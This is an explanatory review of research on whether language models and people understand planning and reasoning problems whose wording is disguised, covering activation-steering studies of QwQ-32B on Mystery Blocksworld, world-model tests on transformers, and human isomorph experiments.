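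QwQ-32B did best with odd mixtures of words, solving 48% of the problems with "whisper, banish, entangle, unmask" and 47% with "illuminate, silence, distill, divest". It solved 14% with the legal vocabulary "prosecute, acquit, testify, appeal" and 5% with the gardening words. An extra cooking vocabulary, "chop, serve, season, taste", fits this pattern less well, since the model solved 27% with it.

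To get a representation of "attack", the researchers took many reasoning traces and found every mention of the word within a window of 100 tokens. They averaged the vectors within each mention, then averaged over all the mentions:

r = (1/|S|) Σ_{s∈S} [(1/|s|) Σ_{i∈s} hᵢ]

Here S is the set of mentions, s is the set of tokens in one mention (including the token just before the word), and hᵢ is the vector of token i at the chosen layer. The researchers repeated this every 200 tokens along the traces to track how the representation changed.

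Two more steps isolate what each action has in common across vocabularies. The first subtracts the average of a vocabulary's four actions from each one, which leaves what distinguishes "attack" from "succumb", "overcome" and "feast". The second averages the results for the same action over all the vocabularies, so "attack", "illuminate" and "plant" yield one shared vector for picking up a block.

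As QwQ-32B reasoned, its representations of the same action under different names grew more alike. The similarity levelled off around 7,000 tokens, typically when the model stopped examining individual actions and began to combine them into plans. Representations from ordinary Blocksworld traces also moved towards the shared vectors, so the change isn't only a response to strange names.

Representations of different actions also became more opposed, which Kharlapenko and colleagues take as a sign that the model was actively distinguishing the actions. This adds little to the first finding, because the four vectors in a vocabulary add up to zero after the subtraction. When one of them moves towards its shared vector, its average similarity to the other three shared vectors must therefore fall.

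The convergence is good evidence that the model's internal representation of "attack" came to depend on the word's role in the problem. That role may be partly grammatical, since the representations of stacking and unstacking, which each involve two blocks, were closer to each other than to those of the other two actions. The analysis covers only the words for actions and facts, so it doesn't show whether the model kept track of which block was where.

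### Putting late representations into early reasoning

The researchers then tested whether the changed representations helped. They collected vectors from solved problems at 7,000 tokens and mixed them into the model's activity between tokens 1,500 and 2,500 on 100 other problems. The inserted vector made up a third of each mixture, and they kept the overall size the same.

With the standard Mystery words, accuracy rose by 10 points when the vectors came from the same vocabulary and by 11 when they were averages over all the vocabularies. These are the largest gains, and each is the best result from four layers. The average gains over the fourteen vocabularies, in percentage points, are much smaller:

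| Layer | Vectors from the same vocabulary | Vectors averaged over vocabularies |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | +1.6 | +1.8 |
| 30 | +0.6 | +1.4 |
| 40 | +0.6 | +1.4 |
| 50 | +0.4 | +0.9 |

Only three of these eight gains are statistically significant, with p-values between 0.02 and 0.05. They are both gains at layer 20 and the gain from the averaged vectors at layer 40. None would remain significant after the strictest usual correction for running eight tests. Still, accuracy rose in all eight cases, while random vectors at layer 20 lowered it slightly.

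The averaged vectors did better at every layer. Kharlapenko and colleagues take this as evidence that the model had formed an abstract idea of each action, independent of its name. But the advantage is under one point, and averaging over more vocabularies also removes noise, which could explain a difference that small.

In a second test, the researchers completely replaced the vectors for actions and facts between tokens 2,000 and 4,000 with the shared vectors. The model did better when each word received the vector for its own role than when the researchers shuffled the vectors among the words. But it stayed reasonably accurate even when a single vector replaced all the action vectors, so it must have got much of the information it needed from elsewhere in the text.

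In the third test, the researchers subtracted the adapted representations instead of adding them. This lowered accuracy by 2.9 points more than subtracting shuffled ones did, with a standard error of about 1.1. The effect is modest, but it is the clearest sign that the model used the representations.

### Complications in the steering results

Adding random noise to the early layers also raised accuracy. The researchers suggest that the noise weakened the words' usual meanings, which would help a model misled by "plant" and "harvest". A gain from steering in those layers is therefore no evidence that the inserted vector contained anything useful.

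The results with shuffled vectors are harder to explain. Shuffled vectors lowered accuracy in the middle layers, as expected if the model needs the right vector for each action, but from about layer 30 on, they helped about as much as the correct ones. Kharlapenko and colleagues suggest that all the action vectors share some useful component, but they tested fewer vocabularies and layers in this experiment and leave the question open.

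When Qwen2.5-32B, the model from which QwQ-32B was made, processed QwQ-32B's traces, its representations adapted in nearly the same way, only a little more slowly. Yet it solved none of the problems in the standard Mystery words by itself, so adapted representations are not enough for planning. The researchers think reasoning training adds a tendency to write text long enough for the adaptation to happen and be useful.

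They saw the same convergence in several other models, including a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 that solved only 8% of the problems with the standard Mystery words. Steering has been shown to help only QwQ-32B. They also tried it on Qwen2.5-32B, using QwQ-32B's traces, but saw no noticeable improvement because that model broke down on such long texts. All the experiments used Blocksworld. The study provides fair evidence that reasoning can change what a strange word means inside a model, and weaker evidence that this change lets the model solve the problem.

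### Information that a model has but cannot use

A representation can match a domain's structure and still be useless for a new task. Kharlapenko and colleagues adapted their method from *ICLR* (2025), which studied how everyday words take on new meanings within a prompt. In *ICLR*, a model reads a long list of words produced by a random walk on a hidden grid, where each word marks one position. After enough steps, the model's representations of the words take on the layout of the grid.

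*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could then use the layout. The researchers gave each model examples of a rule, such as "answer with the word two places down", and asked it to apply the rule to a new word. Open models did badly, with about 40% correct at best on this rule, although their representations reflected the grid. Several did much better when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle. The researchers call a representation inert if a model has it but doesn't use it to produce its answer.

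They also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, which had some success when the words lay along a line but almost none on grids. When the prompt gave the coordinates, Gemini 2.5 Pro made essentially no mistakes. A planning prompt is closer to this easier version because it states the rules, so the failures on hidden grids are weak evidence about whether a reasoning model can use rules it has read.

A model's internal activity can also contain information that its output doesn't show. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) examined models trained on valid plans for domains such as Blocksworld. Probes of the models' internal activity could detect whether an action was valid and whether some facts held. In some cases the activity distinguished valid from invalid actions even though the model's output probabilities did not, so judging such a model by its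 plans alone would underestimate what it had learned.

Failed steering is also hard to interpret. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a very small model on arithmetic puzzles that require search and backtracking. Probes could detect whether its reasoning was on the right track, but steering its activity in the corresponding direction did not consistently improve the reasoning. The model may not have used that information, or it may have used it in a way that simple steering can't reproduce.

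### Good directions from a bad map

The opposite approach is to ignore the network's internal activity and examine what its outputs imply. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, only on directions through Manhattan. Each training route gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "south-west". The models never saw a map of the street network, which had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

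On the usual tests, nearly 100% of the models' next turns were legal, and a model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route between new pairs of places 97% of the time.

Legal next moves are weak evidence, however, because different situations often allow the same ones. In Blocksworld, for example, two towers might both have A on top and B under it, with C and D below in opposite orders. Both towers allow the same first action and the same choices for the second, so a model that confused them would always pass a test of first actions. The legal actions differ only later, when B can come off, because B sits on C in one tower and on D in the other.

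Vafa and colleagues therefore looked at longer continuations. If L(q) is the set of all legal continuations from a state q, and L_model(s) is the set that the model accepts after a sequence of moves s, then a model has recovered the domain if

L_model(s) = L(q) for every state q and every sequence s that leads to q.

This gives two tests. Two routes that reach the same intersection, with the same destination, should allow the same continuations, which the researchers call compression. Routes that reach different states should allow different ones, which they call distinction. They also forced the models to take detours by replacing some of their turns with random legal ones. The table gives the compression scores, and the share of routes that stayed valid as detours became more frequent:

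| Training routes | Compression score (perfect = 1) | No detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with varied street lengths | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The model that found shortest routes so well could not cope with a few unexpected turns. The model trained on random walks handled them far better and had nearly perfect distinction scores, but the map implied by its routes had streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over other streets. When the researchers added errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's own, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan, so occasional random errors don't explain the strange map.

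They ran similar tests on language models with puzzles about who sits where. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on compression, meaning that it often judged the same further statement differently after two equivalent sets of clues. The same test would suit Mystery Blocksworld. An experimenter could give a reasoning model two action sequences that lead to the same state and check whether it gives the same answers about what can follow. Consistent and correct answers over long continuations would be much better evidence that the model understands the rules than a single plan would.

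### The map inside the taxi model

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk model's internal activity and came to a different conclusion. They found a very accurate map in it. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from the activity when the taxi was there, with at least 90% accuracy.

They also showed that the model used this map. In one test, they subtracted the vector for the taxi's current intersection and added the vector for another one next to the destination. The model then chose the right move from the new intersection in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 8% with vectors for random intersections and 0% with no change.

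On their account, the model fails because it loses track of its position. It stores thousands of intersections in a small part of its vector space, so their representations overlap. Training almost never includes routes that are already long but still far from the destination. On such routes, the signal for the current intersection weakens, and the signal for another can become stronger. The model then makes a move that would be legal at a different intersection.

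To test this, they strengthened the signal for the correct position after each move. The share of ordinary routes with an illegal move fell from 8.5% to 2.7%. Success on routes with forced detours rose only from 63% to 72%, so either the correction was too weak for these routes or the model had other problems. Some of the failed routes stayed on real streets but never reached the destination.

This is a measurable form of the distinction between competence and performance. Vafa and colleagues were right that the model's outputs implied an incoherent map, but the model could still have had a coherent one inside it. Similarly, illegal moves in long plans don't by themselves show that a model lacks a coherent internal representation of the planning domain.

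In the two models trained on shortest routes, however, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% and 17% of intersections from the models' internal activity. Both models did have an internal signal for the direction of the destination, which influenced their turns. They gave excellent directions despite having a poor internal map, which makes them a clear example of planning ability without much understanding of the domain.

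Changes in training can improve the implied maps, so poor maps aren't a fixed limit of transformers. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained a transformer to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn. In a comparison by Beckmann and colleagues, this raised the share of street connections that a probe could recover from 82% to 95%. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that predicting several turns at once led to better compression and more robust detours, even with shortest routes as training data.

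### Orbits without gravity

The way a model generalises from a few examples of a new task can also show what it has learned. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on planetary orbits from ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted positions almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, which under Newton's law is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them.

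A model that had learned Newton's law should need few examples to predict forces accurately. This model predicted them poorly, and the formulas that best fitted its predictions made no physical sense. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. Each new sample of solar systems gave a different formula, while a simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

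The researchers also gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet at 450 times and the size of the force at ten of them. Most of the models' predictions for the other times were poor. All three models can surely state Newton's law, but the prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces. The test therefore measures whether a model recognises where a law applies, so a failure is weak evidence that the model doesn't understand the law.

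In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the first transformer's failure to the format of its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, so the network had to learn which positions were close together. It learned this only roughly, so it could hardly discover a law that depends on distance.

Liu and colleagues gave their own transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers and varied how many past positions they could use. With 100 positions, probes could read the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly, and the force less well. With only two, probes could read the force almost perfectly, and the dimensions less well. The first network seems to have continued a curve, as in Kepler's geometry, and the second to have computed a force, as in Newton's mechanics. The curve-fitting network made better long-range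 predictions, so choosing between them by accuracy alone would have favoured the one that used the less general explanation of why planets move.

This evidence comes from probes, so it doesn't establish that the second network used the force to make its predictions. The setting also differs from planning, because these networks had to learn the law from examples, whereas a planning prompt states the rules. An experimenter can therefore remove "province" from the preconditions of "attack" and check, without retraining the model, whether its representation of the action changes along with its plans.

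## How people do on disguised versions of the same problem

A model's drop in performance after renaming should count less against it if people who understand a puzzle also do much worse when its wording changes.

### A human score for ordinary Blocksworld

Valmeekam and colleagues gave 50 people one Blocksworld problem each, picked at random from the problems they used to test models. The participants read the same description of the domain as the models and tried an example first. They wrote a plan in their own words, then translated it by choosing actions from a list. They earned a bonus if the plan was valid. Thirty-nine of them (78%) found a valid plan, and 35 of those plans were as short as possible, although the instructions didn't ask for short plans. In a second study, 17 of 23 people (74%) working without help succeeded.

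Of 50 people, 78% solved a problem with at most five blocks and ordinary names. Few would conclude that the rest didn't know that a covered block has to be uncovered first, since they may have slipped, lost interest or misread the instructions. Recent reasoning models score higher on such problems, but the human figure is rough. With a sample this small, the true rate could easily lie between 65% and 87%.

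The participants all saw the ordinary names, so the study doesn't show how much disguised names like "feast" and "province" would have lowered their scores. Psychologists have studied such changes in other puzzles since the 1970s.

### Monsters, globes and the Tower of Hanoi

John Hayes and Herbert Simon began publishing experiments in 1974 on what they called isomorphs, which are problems with the same states and moves but different stories. They wanted to know how people come to understand a problem from its description. Two of their stories are about three monsters of different sizes holding three globes of different sizes, and both are the three-disc Tower of Hanoi in disguise. Kotovsky and Kushmerick (1991), in *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty*, give the rules, which correspond to the original puzzle like this:

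| | Tower of Hanoi | Monster Move | Monster Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disc becomes | – | a globe | a monster |
| A peg becomes | – | a monster | a globe size |
| One move | Move a disc to another peg | Pass a globe to another monster | Change the size of a monster's globe |
| What can move | Only the smallest disc on a peg | Only the largest globe a monster holds | If globes are the same size, only the largest monster's |
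| Where it can go | Not to a peg with a smaller disc | Not to a monster with a larger globe | Not to the size of a larger monster's globe |

If a formal description of the Tower of Hanoi recorded only which disc is on which peg, renaming alone would turn it into Monster Change. The two puzzles would then be equally hard for a planner, but they are not equally hard for people. Hayes and Simon found that Monster Change problems took people about twice as long as Monster Move problems. Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon tested more versions in 1985. The easiest, the original puzzle with discs and pegs, took less than two minutes, and the hardest took about 29 minutes, 16 times as long.

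o1-preview took about twice as long on logistics problems when random strings replaced the names. People can slow down by much more than that when the same problem is given a new story.

But the monster stories changed more than names. Solvers can see the current state of physical discs and pegs, whereas they have to picture the state in a story. The rules also have different sentence structures, and in Monster Change people have to imagine a globe at a size it doesn't yet have. Mystery Blocksworld keeps the form of each rule and replaces only the words, so the factor of 16 is a poor estimate of how much Mystery names would affect people.

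### Why the harder versions took so long

Kotovsky and Kushmerick attribute the differences to the limits of working memory, which can hold only a little information at once. In one experiment, people were briefly shown single moves and judged whether each was legal. They were fairly quick when the two globes they had to compare were held by the same monster, and slower when different monsters held them. They took longer when they had to imagine more things.

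These delays were far too short to explain the differences in total time, which arose in the first phase of solving. In this phase, which took up most of the time, people moved slowly and ended as far from the goal as they had started. They then finished in about a minute, with few errors and at a similar speed in every version. Kotovsky and Kushmerick infer that remembering and applying the rules at first took up so much memory that people couldn't plan even two moves ahead. When people broke a rule, they had to take the move back and read the rule again, and this practice gradually freed enough memory for planning.

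A computer model of this process has a working memory of about five units. The two rules about which globes can move and where take up three and four units in Monster Move, and four and five in Monster Change. With practice, each rule can take up just one unit. Until then, a solver who is checking the harder rule in Monster Change has no room left in memory for the globes.

The rush at the end suggests that people eventually understood every version equally well. A test that stopped everyone after ten minutes would have shown a large drop on the hard stories but not this eventual understanding. Its low scores would also have been partly accurate, because someone who still breaks the rules and needs reminders doesn't yet understand them well enough to use them. A low score under strange names may therefore mean that the disguise delayed understanding or that it hid understanding the person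 already had.

*Thinking With a Mouse* reports that people who could move the pieces on a screen solved the Monster Change problem in half the time of those who used paper and pencil. This fits the memory explanation, since the screen keeps track of the state. A reasoning model can use its trace like paper, but it has to update the state itself.

### The same route with more illegal moves

A new story doesn't always make a puzzle slower to solve. In Missionaries and Cannibals, three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a small boat, and cannibals must never outnumber missionaries on a bank where there are any missionaries. Jeffries, Polson and colleagues (1977), in *A process model for Missionaries-Cannibals and other river-crossing problems*, compared four versions of the puzzle with different stories. People needed about the same number of legal moves in each version,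 but the number of illegal moves they tried differed greatly.

Researchers count a language model's plan as a failure if it contains one illegal action, but the people in this experiment could make an illegal move and still solve the puzzle. If the first illegal move had ended each attempt, success rates would have differed greatly between stories, even though people who continued reached the goal equally directly in each story.

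People are also slow to apply what they learned from one version to another. In *A Study of Transfer Between Isomorphs of the Tower of Hanoi Problem* (2000), participants practised on a Monster Move problem and then attempted problems about changing sizes. The practice made no difference on the first attempt and clearly helped only on the third. Participants' explanations afterwards had no simple relation to their performance, so what people say about a puzzle is an imperfect guide to their understanding too.

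### Familiar content and the Wason selection task

The best-known evidence that content affects human reasoning comes from a card puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Typically, about one person in ten gets this right.

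In 1982, Richard Griggs and James Cox used the rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. Four cards, each standing for a drinker, showed "beer", "Coke", "22" and "16". About three-quarters of their participants correctly chose the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, although the rule has the same logical form.

This effect is much larger than the one most reasoning models show under renaming, and it would be odd to conclude that people who fail with letters and numbers don't understand the word "if". But again, the two versions differ in more than their names. In the card version the solver has to test whether a rule is true, while in the drinking version the solver has to look for people breaking a law, which may be an easier question whatever the words are.

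In a 2024 study, Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues compared people with language models on Wason's task and two other kinds of logical problem. Both people and models were more accurate when the content supported the logically correct answer. On Wason's task, however, the larger models did better than the people and made different kinds of mistakes. The models tested predate the first reasoning models, so the study provides little evidence about how extended reasoning changes the comparison.

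### Linguistics puzzles in a new spelling

A more recent experiment, *LINGOLY-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2026), gave the same disguised problems to reasoning models and to people. It used 82 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. Each puzzle gives some words or phrases in an unfamiliar language with their translations, and the solver has to work out the grammar and translate new ones. The researchers disguised the languages by changing their spelling, with up to six versions of each puzzle.

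Linguists wrote separate letter-replacement rules for each puzzle because random swaps could destroy the patterns needed to solve it. In Turkish, for example, the ending that means "without" is -siz after e or i, -suz after o or u, -süz after ö or ü, and -sız after a or ı. The vowels in each pair sound similar, which helps a solver find the pattern. A disguise could exchange one pair for another, but splitting a pair would make the puzzle much harder or even impossible.

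The best models' scores fell from about 0.59 with the original spellings to 0.48 with the new ones, where 1 means every answer was exactly right. GPT-5 scored highest on the disguised versions, but its score was 0.29 when each question was graded only on the version GPT-5 did worst on. Khouja and colleagues take this as evidence that its reasoning is brittle, but random slips would also lower a worst-version score. A solver with an independent 80% chance of answering each version correctly would get all six versions of a question right only 26% of the time.

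Models do worse on the disguised puzzles partly because they can't use what they already know of the languages. When the researchers removed the information needed to solve the puzzles, GPT-4o still answered 8% of the original questions correctly, compared with 2% of the disguised ones. In one case it translated a sentence into Welsh without that information. Disguising the puzzles lowered scores especially sharply for some widely spoken languages, such as Japanese and Italian. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain the whole drop, because scores fell similarly on five puzzles that the organisers hadn't yet published online.

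### The human trial

Changing the spelling might also make the puzzles harder for someone with no knowledge of the language. To measure this, Khouja and colleagues recruited 172 people who had a degree and spoke only English, and randomly assigned half to disguised puzzles. Each person spent 30 to 45 minutes on one of six easy puzzles, which the competition had designed for children aged 10 to 14. The paper gives two sets of figures for the models on the same six puzzles:

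| Solvers | Original spelling | Disguised | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 21.7% | 16.0% | 5.7 |
| Models, according to the main text | 45% | 37% | 8.6 |
| Models, according to the appendix | 27.8% | 15.0% | 12.8 |

According to the main text, the reasoning models also lost only 5.8 points, about the same as people. According to the appendix, models lost about twice as much as people, but that figure is an average over all the models, with no separate figure for those that reason. The large difference between the two averages is unexplained, so the study's comparison between people and models is uncertain.

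The human drop is uncertain too. It was statistically significant in one test (p = 0.041) but narrowly missed significance in another that allowed for differences between the puzzles (p = 0.059). By the second analysis, the true drop could be anything from zero to about 12 points.

A bigger problem is that most participants could hardly do the puzzles in either spelling. Guessing would have scored about 9% on average, and only half the participants did better than chance. The trial therefore mixes people who had worked out the grammar with people who hadn't. Among those who beat chance, the estimated drop was 5.1 points, but it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Fewer people beat chance with the new spellings (43%) than with the original (57%), so those who did in each group may not be comparable.

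Two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad checked the disguised puzzles and confirmed that the same steps still solved them. One thought the new spelling made the puzzles slightly harder, and the other thought it made no difference for a newcomer. Both found it disorienting themselves because they knew the original spelling. These are only two people's impressions, but they suggest that familiarity with the original can hinder an expert.

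### Similar drops with different causes

People's results undermine the argument that anyone who understands a problem should do equally well however it is worded, but they don't show that models do worse for the same reason people do. In the monster puzzles, people struggled to keep a few rules and objects in mind. A language model can refer back to the exact rules in its prompt at every step, so it can't be limited by a working memory of five items. People working on disguised linguistics puzzles also seem to have given up sooner, while reasoning models usually write more when the names are strange.

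Models have their own difficulties with disguised names, such as long random strings and the strong associations of words like "harvest". A person could avoid much of this by writing a short glossary, drawing the blocks and working from the drawing. DeepSeek-R1 did much better when Obadinma and Zhu asked it to write such a glossary. This is compatible with the model understanding the rules, though a person who knew what the strange words meant might well have thought of writing a glossary without being asked.

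The size of a drop in performance therefore matters less than whether performance recovers with more time and better tools. People who eventually solved the hard monster puzzles finished them as quickly and cleanly as the easy ones, which is good evidence that they had come to understand the rules. If a model kept making the same illegal move even with a glossary and plenty of room to reason, the unfamiliar names would not explain its failure.
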